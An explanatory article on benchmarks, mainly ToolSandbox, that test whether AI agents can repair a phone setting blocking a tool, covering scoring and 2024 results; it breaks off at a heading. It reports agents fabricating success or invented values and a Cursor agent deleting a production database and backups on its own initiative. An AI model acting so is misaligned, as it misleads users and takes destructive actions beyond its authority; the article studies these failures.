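# How benchmarks test whether AI agents can find and fix the setting that blocks a tool

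## Why a tool can fail when the agent has called it correctly

A person asks the assistant on a phone to text a friend. The assistant is an agent, a language model that acts by calling tools and reading what they return. It looks up the friend's number and then makes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, it calls `send_message` with the phone number and the text. The function and both arguments are correct, but the message isn't sent because the phone's cellular service is off. The agent gets back an error message labeled `ConnectionError`.

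That call is already correct. To do what the person asked, the agent has to work out that cellular service is off, turn it on with a different tool, and send the message again. Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) to test whether agents can do this. The text-message example comes from the simulated phone in *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple.

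The simulated phone is a set of small databases that store contacts, messages and reminders, as well as whether cellular service, Wi-Fi and location service are on. Together, these facts make up the world state, which tools read and change. A setting is a changeable part of the world state that determines whether a tool works. For example, `send_message` works only while cellular service is on, even though cellular service is not one of its arguments. This kind of hidden reliance is called a state dependency. Dependencies can be nested, as when low battery mode stops the agent from turning cellular service on.

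The person in the example is also a language model. This simulated user has a goal (get the message sent), a few facts to share if the agent asks, and a tool for ending the conversation. It makes its request without mentioning cellular service. Lu and colleagues write that an agent can discover a state dependency only by trial and error, so the agent should be judged on how it responds to the first failed call rather than on the failure itself.

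When a tool call fails, the agent has little information to act on. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation so far. The developer documentation for Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools, advises programmers on its *Errors* page to include a hint about recovery in that text, since the text is "the only thing the model has to work with".

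### Four steps, and how each one goes wrong

To recover, the agent has to notice that the call failed, diagnose the cause, fix it, and resume the user's task. When all goes well, the transcript (the record of every message and tool call) is short. `send_message` returns a `ConnectionError`, and the agent calls `set_cellular_service` to turn the service on. It then calls `send_message` again with the same arguments and tells the user that the message was sent.

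An agent that doesn't notice the `ConnectionError` tells the user that the message is on its way. This is a fabrication, a final answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported result as fact. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) distinguishes it from honest failure, in which the agent reports that it could not get the result or gives no result at all. A user who is told that the message couldn't be sent can call the friend instead, while one who is told that it was sent will wait for a reply. A failure is even harder to notice when the tool returns no error. In one run that the paper describes, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows, which was actually $48,750.

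An agent that fails to diagnose the problem keeps calling `send_message` with the same number and text and getting the same error, or it adds a country code to the phone number, as if the argument were wrong. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change while the agent is working, documents both habits. Agents keep repeating a call with similar arguments without checking the state of the environment, and they mistake a lockout caused by a policy for an error in the parameters. In the text-message case, the sign of a failed diagnosis would be a run of `send_message` calls with no call in between that reads or changes a setting.

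An agent can identify the cause and still fail to fix it. It might explain that cellular service seems to be off but not use the tool it has for turning the service on. It might also make the right calls at the wrong time. Many models can issue several tool calls at once, which saves time when the calls are independent. But sending a message depends on cellular service already being on, so if the agent issues `set_cellular_service` and `send_message` together, the first call succeeds and the second returns another `ConnectionError`. Lu and colleagues show GPT-4 making this mistake with a holiday search while Wi-Fi was off.

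The last way to fail is to fix the setting but forget to send the message. The agent turns on cellular service, correctly reports that it is on, and stops. Its last tool call succeeded, but the friend has received nothing. Lu and colleagues describe a related failure in tasks that lack a necessary tool, where models "get lost in solving immediate errors" and lose track of the main objective.

A final-state check scores a run by whether the world state at the end meets set conditions. If one condition is that the message exists, the check would detect any of these failures, but it would score them all the same. Identifying which step failed requires the transcript or a scoring method that checks intermediate steps.

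### Which response fits which failure

Turning on a setting is the right response to only some failures. It helps to sort failures by what the agent should do, which is usually to repeat the call, change its arguments, change the environment, use another tool, or stop and report.

Repeating the call is the right response to a transient failure, which may clear if the agent tries again. Woo and colleagues give the example of a data request that returns HTTP 503, the web's code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, recommends retrying immediately after a rare glitch, retrying after a delay when the service is busy, and cancelling and reporting the failure when it is unlikely to clear. It also warns that a service may carry out a request and then fail to send its reply, in which case a retry can charge a customer's credit card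 twice. When an agent can't tell whether its call took effect, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the state of the outside system before any retry.

Other failures come from the call itself. If a flight-booking tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the agent should call the tool again with a later date, but it can do so only if it sees the explanation. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal to change the standard, describes the coding tool Cursor sending the same rejected request three times because the error message never reached the model. Some catalogues of tool-use errors list only mistakes in the agent's calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises one of them, ToolScan, whose seven error types include wrong argument values, invented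 function names and redundant calls. None of the seven covers a text message that fails because there is no cellular service.

The failure behind that message calls for a change to the environment. It is a removable block, meaning a lasting failure whose cause the agent is able and allowed to change. Removable blocks also occur outside phones. *EDGE* (2026), which traces errors in systems made of several agents, has a category for "environment setup errors", which covers missing prerequisites and faulty permissions, resources and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another). Whether such an error is removable depends on what the agent is allowed to change.

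An agent that cannot clear a block may be able to work around it. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent in a simulated shop two ways to get the same product data. If `get_product_details` stays out of service for the whole task, the agent can use `search_product_by_name` instead.

Sometimes the agent should stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues give the example of a data service that returns HTTP 403 because the request lacks an access token, which retrying will not supply. This is a standing block, a lasting failure whose cause the agent cannot change or is not allowed to change. Many permission errors are of this kind and should be left alone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lets an agent give up over a broken tool only when no substitute exists. The agent should then report the failure rather than return an invented or partial result. Agents can also stop too soon.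 *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes coding agents that escalate, or hand the problem back, after a temporary failure even though a repair is still possible.

The agent has to infer an error's class, because the error message does not include it. Woo and colleagues list a dropped connection among the transient errors, which is sensible in general. On the simulated phone, however, `ConnectionError` means that a switch is off, and it will stay off until someone turns it on. They also have a class for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, where the right action depends on the context. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the agent cannot directly observe whether an error reflects a temporary fault. Retrying once is often an easy way to find out, provided that repeating the action does no harm. If the same error comes back, a lasting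 cause becomes more likely, and by the fifth identical attempt the agent is learning very little.

Several research groups classify agents' responses without a category for repair. Woo and colleagues have the agent repeat, correct or stop. Chen and colleagues have it retry, switch tools or escalate, and Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, have it retry, reroute or end gracefully. These lists suit the faults that each group studies, but they can hide a repair. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classifies a response by the agent's next tool call, counting a call to the same tool as a retry and a call to any other tool as a switch. By that rule, an agent that responds to the `ConnectionError` by turning on cellular service has "switched", and so has an agent that gives up on texting and sends an email.

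### Why repair is harder than a retry

A retry takes almost no work because the agent already has the function name and the arguments. Correcting an argument is harder, but the fault is in the call, and the error message often points to it. Repairing a setting is harder still because the call itself is correct. The agent needs to know that text messages travel over the cellular network, guess from the word "connection" which of several settings is responsible, and pick the tool that changes that setting. Lu and colleagues describe this as combining knowledge about the world with feedback from the environment. The agent must also keep track of the unsent message, and a nested dependency adds another unfinished task.

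The other difficulty is that the phone belongs to someone else. A harmless retry that fails leaves the phone as it was, but a repair leaves a setting changed even if the message never goes out. The owner may have turned cellular service off to avoid roaming charges, or put the phone in low battery mode because the charger is at home. In ToolSandbox, the simulated user is instructed to let the agent turn off low battery mode and turn on cellular service, Wi-Fi or location service. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not address mandatory confirmation, where the agent has to ask before it acts. It therefore tests whether an agent can make a repair that the user would accept, but provides much less evidence about whether the agent can recognize which repairs are acceptable.

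Outside a benchmark, the wrong repair can do serious damage. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), instead of asking for help, the agent tried to resolve the problem by deleting a storage volume. This also deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups, which led to a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the head of PocketOS, who wrote that the agent had decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem this way. The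 agent had noticed an obstacle and acted to remove it, which is what a test of repair rewards, but it had no authority to delete the volume.

### Why benchmarks with working tools cannot measure this

Most benchmarks for tool use don't test how an agent handles a tool that fails after a correct call. Tian and colleagues model the usual benchmark as a decision process in which a valid call reliably returns the documented output, so the agent's main possible mistake is choosing the wrong function or arguments. Zhu and colleagues call this the "happy path". An agent can earn a perfect score on it without ever meeting an error it did not cause, so the score doesn't measure how well it would recover from one.

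A test of repair needs a stored setting, a tool that fails while the setting has the wrong value, and another tool that lets the agent change it. Making tools fail at random is not enough. If a fault has no cause in the world state, the agent has nothing to repair. Chen and colleagues also observe that if a random fault clears on the next call, an agent that retries everything will look robust. Earlier benchmarks had some of the necessary parts. Lu and colleagues note that API-Bank, ToolTalk and τ-bench already included tools that change the world state, but did not study cases where one tool's success depends on a state that another tool controls.

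## The ToolSandbox test: a phone in low battery mode

ToolSandbox tests whether an agent can fix a blocked tool on a simulated phone, where one setting can block changes to another. In the simpler tasks, a tool fails because a setting is off, and the agent has to turn it on. Low battery mode makes the task harder because the agent's first attempt to turn the setting on fails too.

### How the phone works

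The phone is a Python program. Each of its 34 tools is a Python function, and they cover 11 areas, including contacts, messages, reminders, maps and system settings. Most tools work entirely inside the program, but a handful fetch live data, such as stock prices, from outside web services.

ToolSandbox keeps the world state in an object called the Execution Context. Every tool can read and change this object without receiving it as an argument, which makes state dependencies possible. The agent cannot access the object directly, so it can change a setting only by calling a tool.

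The user, the agent and the execution environment exchange messages, and whichever role receives a message sends the next one. After hearing from the user, the agent can reply or make a tool call. ToolSandbox converts the call into Python and sends it to the execution environment, which runs it in an interactive console and returns the output, including any error. All the messages go into one shared record, but by default each role can read only the messages it sent or received. The user can't see the agent's tool calls, so it learns that a setting has changed only if the agent mentions it.

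Four settings determine which tools work. Sending a message requires cellular service, searching the web for something like a stock price requires Wi-Fi, and any tool that uses the phone's current position requires location service. The fourth setting is low battery mode. While it is on, the agent cannot turn on any of the other three. If cellular service is already on, `send_message` works whether or not low battery mode is on.

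Training on text about phones helps a model with some of these dependencies more than others. It can guess that a text message needs a cellular connection, but the rule about low battery mode is less realistic. On an iPhone, Low Power Mode reduces background activity, but the owner can still switch on cellular data. Knowledge of real phones therefore gives an agent no reason to suspect low battery mode until a tool call fails because of it.

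### Sending one message

Suppose the user wants to text a friend whose number the agent already has, but cellular service is off and low battery mode is on. The agent calls `send_message` and gets a `ConnectionError`. It works out that cellular service is probably off and calls `set_cellular_service_status` (shortened earlier to `set_cellular_service`), which returns a `PermissionError` because of low battery mode. The agent turns that mode off with `set_low_battery_mode_status`. It can then turn on cellular service and repeat `send_message`, which succeeds.

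Lu and colleagues compare this to keeping a call stack, a running program's list of the jobs it has started but not finished. By the time the agent turns off low battery mode, it has two unfinished jobs, sending the message and turning on cellular service. It has to go back to the cellular service first, because the message can't be sent without it.

An agent could also read the settings before it tries anything, or it could go back to the message too soon. The three paths look like this:

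| Call | Respond to each error | Check the settings first | Retry the message too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send message: `ConnectionError` | Read cellular service: off | Send message: `ConnectionError` |
| 2 | Turn on cellular: `PermissionError` | Read low battery mode: on | Turn on cellular: `PermissionError` |
| 3 | Turn off low battery mode | Turn off low battery mode | Turn off low battery mode |
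| 4 | Turn on cellular | Turn on cellular | Send message: `ConnectionError` |
| 5 | Send message | Send message | Turn on cellular |
| 6 | | | Send message |
| **Failed calls** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Checking first takes five calls, the same as responding to each error. It avoids both errors, but an error does no harm on this phone, so the benefit is small. If nothing is wrong with the phone, checking first takes three calls instead of one. It would be more valuable with tools whose failed calls leave something half done. Models also don't reliably check first. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare an agent's failed and successful runs on customer-service tasks and identify the skills it lacked. It repeated the analysis ten times, and "precondition verification" was among the missing skills every time.

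The early retry adds only one call, but it shows that the agent has lost track of which step comes next. Lu and colleagues print a run in which GPT-4 turns off low battery mode, then requests the phone's current location before turning on location service. Such detours also use up turns, and each run has a maximum number of them. In another run they print, GPT-4o spends most of its turns on settings and reaches the maximum before finishing the user's task.

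Some agents never return to the unfinished job. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) ran newer models on ToolSandbox and printed excerpts in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*. In one, the user has no cell phone signal and asks the agent to get it working. The agent, which runs on the open-weight model Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, tries to turn on cellular service and gets the `PermissionError`. It turns off low battery mode, then writes to the user about the cellular service without ever having turned it on.

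In another pair of excerpts from the same model, the user can't access their current location. In one run, the agent's prompt included advice, distilled from earlier attempts, to disable low battery mode before enabling location services. The agent read both settings and changed them in the right order without errors. In the other run, the agent also received suggestions for which tool to call next. It tried to turn on location service, got the `PermissionError`, and apologized that it could not modify the phone's settings. The suggestions it had just received included the tool for turning off low battery mode, but the agent stopped without calling it.

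### Calls issued together

The agent could issue several tool calls in parallel to save time. This works for reading two settings, because neither reading affects the other, but the agent must turn off low battery mode before it can turn on cellular service.

When an agent issues dependent calls together, the result could depend on which call finishes first. ToolSandbox removes this element of chance by making parallel calls collide whenever its execution environment detects that they depend on one another. Lu and colleagues call this following Murphy's Law, and they intend it as a penalty for using parallel calls where they don't belong.

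Suppose an agent trying to send the text message has already seen the `ConnectionError` and the `PermissionError`, so it knows what to do. It issues all three remaining calls together. Low battery mode goes off, but the call to turn on cellular service returns another `PermissionError` and the message returns another `ConnectionError`. The agent then issues the two failed calls together. Cellular service comes on, but the message fails again. The agent sends the message alone, and it goes through. The whole run takes eight calls, five of which fail. It also saves no time, because the agent needs three rounds after the initial errors, the same number as if it had made one call per round.

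This is a strict rule. An execution environment that ran the calls in the order listed would have sent the message in the first batch. Some real systems work that way, and an agent designed for one of them would look worse on ToolSandbox than in use. Still, an agent that doesn't know how its calls will run has no reason to assume they will run in order. The rule does make a failure harder to interpret, because an agent can understand the dependency, list the calls in the right order, and lose time only because it sent them together.

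### What the agent has to go on

The agent's two-sentence prompt consists of "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions" and an instruction to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. Both sentences are about getting the function arguments right, and neither mentions settings or errors. Lu and colleagues left specific information about the test environment out of the prompt.

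Hwang and colleagues added a few sentences of instructions telling agents not to give up before trying the available tools. If a call failed, the agent was to try another tool or "first resolve what it depends on, then call it again". On 207 ToolSandbox tasks, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.579 to 0.645 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.588 to 0.621 for gemma-4-E4B-it. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B went from 0.545 to 0.594, but that difference was not statistically significant. These averages cover all kinds of tasks, so they don't show how much the instructions help with low battery mode, but they suggest that some agents fail on ToolSandbox because they stop trying too early.

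The agent also has the error messages, which Lu and colleagues made informative so that it could work out which tool would resolve the problem. In the runs that Hwang and colleagues print, the agent can read in the `PermissionError` that the service can't be turned on in low battery mode, so it only has to find the tool that turns the mode off, without diagnosing the problem itself.

The tool documentation may also reveal the cause of the `ConnectionError`. Each tool has a docstring, a description that programmers write inside the code. The docstring for `send_message` lists `ConnectionError` under the heading "Raises", with the explanation "If cellular service is not on". An agent with access to that line could look up the cause after seeing the error. It could also learn before its first call that messages need cellular service, which would weaken the claim that agents can discover these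 dependencies only through trial and error.

It is less certain that the agent sees the "Raises" line. Models usually receive tool documentation as a schema, a structured summary with fields for the tool's name, description and parameters. There is no standard field for exceptions, so the line would reach the model only if the program copied it into the description. Lu and colleagues write that their program converts docstrings into a schema, but the figure they cite shows a tool call being converted into Python, and they don't print a finished schema. They also write that the agent still has the documentation for return values in a variant of the test that deletes each tool's one-line summary. This suggests that the "Raises" line does get through, because return values have no standard field either, so the program probably passes along more of the docstring than the summary and the arguments.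 But they don't list exceptions among the things the agent can still read.

If the line reaches the model, the low battery task requires very little diagnosis, because the documentation explains the `ConnectionError` and the `PermissionError` is self-explanatory. The agent still has to choose the right tools, use them in the right order and remember the message. If the line doesn't reach the model, the agent also has to infer that the `ConnectionError` concerns cellular service rather than Wi-Fi. Either way, the error text identifies low battery mode, so the nested part of the task mostly tests whether the agent can follow a chain of repairs and then return to the original request.

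### A user who has already agreed

GPT-4o plays the user. Its instructions include a goal, a statement of what the user knows and doesn't know, a sample conversation, and rules for responding when the agent runs into trouble. Several of these rules affect what the test measures.

The most important instruction tells the user to let the agent change the settings. The agent doesn't know about this instruction. If it asks for permission to turn off low battery mode, the user should say yes, and the exchange uses up two messages. If it doesn't ask, the user can't object, because the user can't see the tool calls. Either way, the agent can go on to send the message. The instructions also don't have the user ask the agent to turn low battery mode back on afterward.

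Under another rule, when the agent says it can't complete the task, the user has to offer more information or, if it has none that would help, tell the agent to use its tools to figure things out. So the user should prompt an agent that gives up after the `PermissionError` to try again. The user ends the conversation only after five failed tries. Real users might give up sooner. But when the agent reports success, the user ends the conversation even if it can't tell whether the report is true. If the agent falsely says it sent the message, only the scoring can catch the error.

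The simulated user sometimes breaks its rules, such as by inventing facts or acting as the assistant. When given only a goal, it invented something in 12.4% of runs and failed to follow instructions in another 6.2%. After Lu and colleagues added the statement of what the user knows and the sample conversation, the combined rate fell to about 8%. The rate was nearly the same whether the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these mistakes shouldn't favor one agent over another.

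ToolSandbox assumes the user's consent and leaves mandatory confirmation out of scope. Lu and colleagues observe that most designs for tool-using agents let the model decide when to ask for confirmation. One remedy they raise is to have the software around the model enforce it.

The right answer would be different on the same phone if the owner had said to leave low battery mode on. The agent would then have no permitted way to clear the `PermissionError` and would have to explain that it couldn't send the message. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks along these lines for ToolSandbox and other benchmarks. It extracts the rules an agent is supposed to follow and creates requests that would break them, so the correct response may be to refuse. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer changes the phone's settings, not the agent.

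### Turning a simple task into a test of repair

Lu and colleagues built harder scenarios from simpler ones. One annotator began with requests that take a single tool call, such as creating a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a given timestamp, latitude and longitude. The annotator then made the request more natural by asking for a reminder for 5 p.m. tomorrow at a particular Whole Foods, so the agent has to work out the date and search for the store's location. To test repair, the annotator kept the request the same but switched Wi-Fi off at the start, so the location search fails until the agent turns it on.

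This method pairs the broken version with a working one, so if an agent can create the reminder when Wi-Fi is on but not when it is off, the setting is the likely reason. The annotator could also make the task impossible by withholding a necessary tool, or combine several complications. A second annotator then tried to complete each task while seeing only what the agent would see. The team also ran at least four rounds of tests with models to catch remaining mistakes.

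The finished benchmark has 1,032 scenarios, of which 192 involve a state dependency, but probably far fewer distinct tasks. Lu and colleagues present the tools in eight ways, and the number of scenarios in every category is a multiple of eight, so each task probably appears once in each format. That would leave 129 tasks, including 24 with a state dependency, and some of these are rewordings of one another. Lu and colleagues count 120 milestones (events that a successful run must include) that check the low battery mode setting, or 15 after dividing by eight. The nested case therefore seems to be tested by at most 15 tasks.

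The eight formats also vary in how much they help the agent. In one, the agent gets only the tools the task requires. If a texting task comes with a tool for turning off low battery mode, the agent can guess that it will need that tool. Other formats add three, ten, or all of the unneeded tools, starting with those that most resemble the necessary ones. An agent that needs to turn on cellular service may also have to rule out the tools for Wi-Fi and location service. The remaining formats add three unneeded tools and remove or obscure part of the documentation. In one of them, `send_message` becomes `messages_0`, and the agent has to learn what each tool does from its description.

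## How ToolSandbox scores a repair, and how models did

An agent can send a message from the simulated phone in several ways. It might check the settings first or wait for an error, and it might look up the friend's number before or after turning on cellular service. ToolSandbox therefore gives credit for each of certain events and averages the credit, rather than comparing the agent's calls with one correct sequence. As a result, an agent can earn a fairly good score for a repair without doing what the user asked.

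### Milestones and minefields

A milestone is an event that must happen in a successful run. Lu and colleagues list four for a task in which the user wants to text a friend while cellular service is off:

1. Cellular service changes to on in the settings database.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments.
4. The messaging database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text.

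The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third, and the third must come before the fourth.

ToolSandbox keeps a snapshot of its databases at every turn. It compares milestones with snapshots and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. A setting such as cellular service needs an exact match, so its similarity is either 0 or 1. ToolSandbox scores message text with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. If a milestone covers several fields, its similarity is the geometric mean of theirs. For example, if a milestone covers only a phone number and message text, and the number is correct and the text scores 0.64, the similarity is the square root of 1 × 0.64, or 0.8. If the number is wrong, the similarity is 0 whatever the text scores.

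The score for the whole run is an ordinary average over the milestones:

$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

Here *m* is the number of milestones, *v* is a milestone, and *f* pairs it with a snapshot. ToolSandbox considers only pairings that keep the milestones in a permitted order, and it uses the one with the highest average. Because of the order restriction, if an agent calls `send_message` while cellular service is off, the call is correct but comes too early to count as the third milestone. The agent has to call the tool again after the repair to get credit.

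A milestone can also refer to another milestone. This lets ToolSandbox check that a database stayed the same between two events, or that one tool's output appeared in a later step.

Minefields are events that must not happen. ToolSandbox scores them in the same way as milestones, and any minefield score above zero wipes out the score for the run:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{score}_{M+} & \text{if } \text{score}_{M-} = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

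Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in the 224 scenarios they label Insufficient Information, where they withhold a tool that the task requires. In one, the agent cannot find out the current time. Any call to `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the time between two timestamps, would therefore contain an invented value, so that call is a minefield. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool, and scored 0.

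### A score of 0.6 for an unsent message

To illustrate the scoring rules above, suppose that a task has five milestones and that the agent can't send a text message because low battery mode is on and cellular service is off. The agent fixes both settings and finds the friend's number, then stops.

| Milestone | What the agent did | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery mode is off | Turned it off | 1 |
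| Cellular service is on | Turned it on | 1 |
| Agent searches for the contact | Found the number | 1 |
| Agent calls `send_message` after the repairs | Made no such call | 0 |
| Message is in the database | Sent nothing | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.6** |

The friend has received nothing, so the user would call this run a failure. The agent gets 0.6 whether it admits the message is unsent or claims to have sent it, because none of the five milestones covers what it tells the user.

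Partial credit helps diagnose failures. In the run where GPT-4o used up its turns on settings, the intermediate milestones showed that it had solved the state dependency and requested the phone's location, so Lu and colleagues could conclude that it needed to make the repairs in fewer turns.

However, an average score doesn't show how many tasks a model completed. GPT-4o averaged 84.0 out of 100 on tasks with a state dependency. If successful runs scored 100 and failed runs scored 0, it completed 84% of those tasks. If failed runs instead scored 60, like the one with the unsent message, it completed only 60%. Lu and colleagues don't publish success rates, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

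A later paper, *WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested a method that extracts workflows from an agent's past runs, including what has to be true before each action. On 76 ToolSandbox tasks, the paper measured the share of tasks solved separately from the average share of milestones missed. By those measures, the unsent message counts as an unsolved task with 40% of its milestones missed.

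### Results from 2024

Lu and colleagues tested 13 models, all of which are now old. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the eight proprietary ones. State Dependency covers 192 of the 1,032 scenarios. The "Solvable tasks" scores leave out the Insufficient Information scenarios and come from a recalculation explained below.

| Model | State Dependency | All tasks | Solvable tasks | Insufficient Information | Turns, State Dependency | Turns, all tasks |
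|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.5 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 44.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 42.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.5 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 57.3 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.5 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.5 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 39.4 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
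| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.5 | 65.5 | 15.9 | 12.2 |

The top three models score within two points of one another, which is too close to rank them. The scores probably come from only 24 distinct tasks, so each task accounts for about four points.

The simulated user also adds some noise to the scores, because it made mistakes in roughly 8% of runs. A mistake could ruin a run that the agent would otherwise have finished, or help the agent by revealing something it was supposed to find out. The scores are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

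The five open-weight models did much worse. Hermes-2-Pro scored 27.1 on State Dependency and Mistral-7B scored 19.5. Both struggled to recognize when to call a tool, and Mistral sometimes wrote a program instead. Command-R+ scored 4.0, Command-R scored 3.1 and Gorilla scored 0.0. These three could call a tool but couldn't read its response in the setup that Lu and colleagues used, so they never saw the `ConnectionError` they needed to diagnose. Their scores reflect that missing feature and are little evidence of how well they would reason about a phone setting that blocks a tool.

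### Why some larger models did worse

GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 by more than 13 points on State Dependency, and Claude 3 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus by 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4 and Opus tend to issue dependent tool calls in parallel, because ToolSandbox makes such calls conflict.

A collision doesn't directly reduce the score. Suppose the agent turns on Wi-Fi and searches for a holiday in the same batch. The search fails, but the agent earns the milestone for turning on Wi-Fi and can still get full credit by searching again. It loses points only if it gives up, runs out of turns or makes a mistake after the failed search. So if parallel calls explain the lower scores of GPT-4 and Opus, those models must often have failed to recover from collisions.

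That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the models made this mistake, and they didn't rerun them with parallel calls switched off. Model size alone doesn't predict the results either. GPT-4o, their strongest model overall, scored 84.0, while Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, scored five points below Opus.

The second fault Lu and colleagues identify is losing track of the original problem, as when GPT-4 requested the phone's location before turning on location service. This adds turns but doesn't lower the score if the agent finishes the task. GPT-4's turn count fits this diagnosis. It averaged 19.5 turns on State Dependency tasks, compared with 15.9 for Opus. Lu and colleagues advise comparing turn counts only between models with similar scores, because a model can also finish quickly by being confidently wrong. GPT-4's and Opus's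 scores are about five points apart.

Telling an agent which tool to call next prevents only some failures. Hwang and colleagues gave three open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 the correct next tool at every turn of ToolSandbox tasks. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.137 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, by 0.064 for gpt-oss-20b, and by 0.078 for gemma-4-E4B-it. Choosing the wrong tool caused only 4% of the remaining failures. In the rest, the agent didn't call a tool it needed, called one before its prerequisites were in place, or used the wrong arguments. Giving up was the most common failure. These results cover all kinds of ToolSandbox tasks, not just repairs, but they suggest that an agent can know which tool to call next and still fail to complete a repair.

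ReAct prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions, barely helped either. When Lu and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o's overall average went from 73.0 to 73.6 and GPT-4's from 64.3 to 65.2, while Opus's and Sonnet's each changed by 0.1. Lu and colleagues suggest that the errors and the conversation with the user already gave the models enough chances to reconsider. They don't break the ReAct results down by category, so the average could hide a larger effect on State Dependency, though that effect would have to be modest or offset by losses in other categories.

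### Was State Dependency really hard?

Lu and colleagues name three categories as challenging even for the most capable models: State Dependency, Insufficient Information and Canonicalization, which means converting everyday wording into the form a tool requires, such as turning "this Friday" into a date. Yet all eight proprietary models scored higher on State Dependency than their overall average, Sonnet by more than 20 points. All eight also scored higher on State Dependency than on Canonicalization, where GPT-4o scored 76.6 and Sonnet 65.5.

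This is partly because the overall average includes the Insufficient Information tasks, on which many models did badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 22.3. In one run it had only a tool for searching contacts and invented another called `remove_contact`. Mistral-7B scored highest, at 76.8, but Lu and colleagues attribute this to its weakness, since a model that rarely manages to call a tool will rarely call a forbidden one.

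The tasks with insufficient information can be removed from the average. Of the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios, 152 take a single tool call, 656 take several, and 224 have insufficient information. Weighting the three category scores by these counts reproduces the published overall averages, so weighting only the first two gives an average for the solvable tasks.

By that standard, GPT-4o's lead on State Dependency shrinks from 11 points to 2.5, and Opus's from 5.3 to 2. GPT-4 goes from 4.9 points above its average to 3.6 below. But Sonnet and Haiku still score at least 10 points higher on State Dependency than on solvable tasks overall. For both Gemini models the lead grows, because they did unusually well on Insufficient Information. Low scores on Insufficient Information therefore explain most of GPT-4o's lead but little of Sonnet's.

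Partial credit may explain some of the rest. If the phone works, an agent that finds the friend's number but never sends the message reaches one of three milestones (the search, the call and the message) and scores 0.33. If the agent first has to repair two settings and does so, it reaches three of five milestones and scores 0.6, even though it still hasn't sent the message. An agent that finds the number but gives up at the first error scores only 0.2 on the blocked phone. Extra milestones therefore raise the scores of agents that are good at changing settings but bad at finishing, and lower the scores of agents that can't change the settings.

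The extra turns that State Dependency tasks take are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem. GPT-4o averaged 17.4 turns on these tasks, compared with 12.2 overall and 12.9 on tasks with several tool calls. Some of that increase is unavoidable because repairing a setting takes turns. When Lu and colleagues compare ToolSandbox with other benchmarks, they count every message as a turn, so a tool call and its response take two. If the turn counts here follow the same rule, an agent that responds to errors as they come needs four extra turns to repair one setting and eight to repair two. GPT-4o took 4.5 more turns than on tasks with several calls, which is about what the repairs would require. Its average therefore gives little sign of wasted turns, although individual runs did waste some.

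A better test of difficulty would compare each blocked task with the same task on a working phone. The annotators' method produced such pairs, but Lu and colleagues report only category averages. From those averages, it seems the best models of 2024 could usually repair a setting, though it took extra turns, and had more trouble with dates and with recognizing that a tool was missing. State Dependency was much harder for the five weaker open-weight models, each of which scored lower on it than its overall average.

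The scores also show that persistence can help on one kind of task and hurt on another. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked close to the top at getting past errors it could fix (State Dependency) but last at stopping when a tool was missing (Insufficient Information). Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 12 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on State Dependency but 54 points higher on Insufficient Information. Someone choosing between the two models by repair scores alone would miss the larger difference.

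### What later tests measure instead

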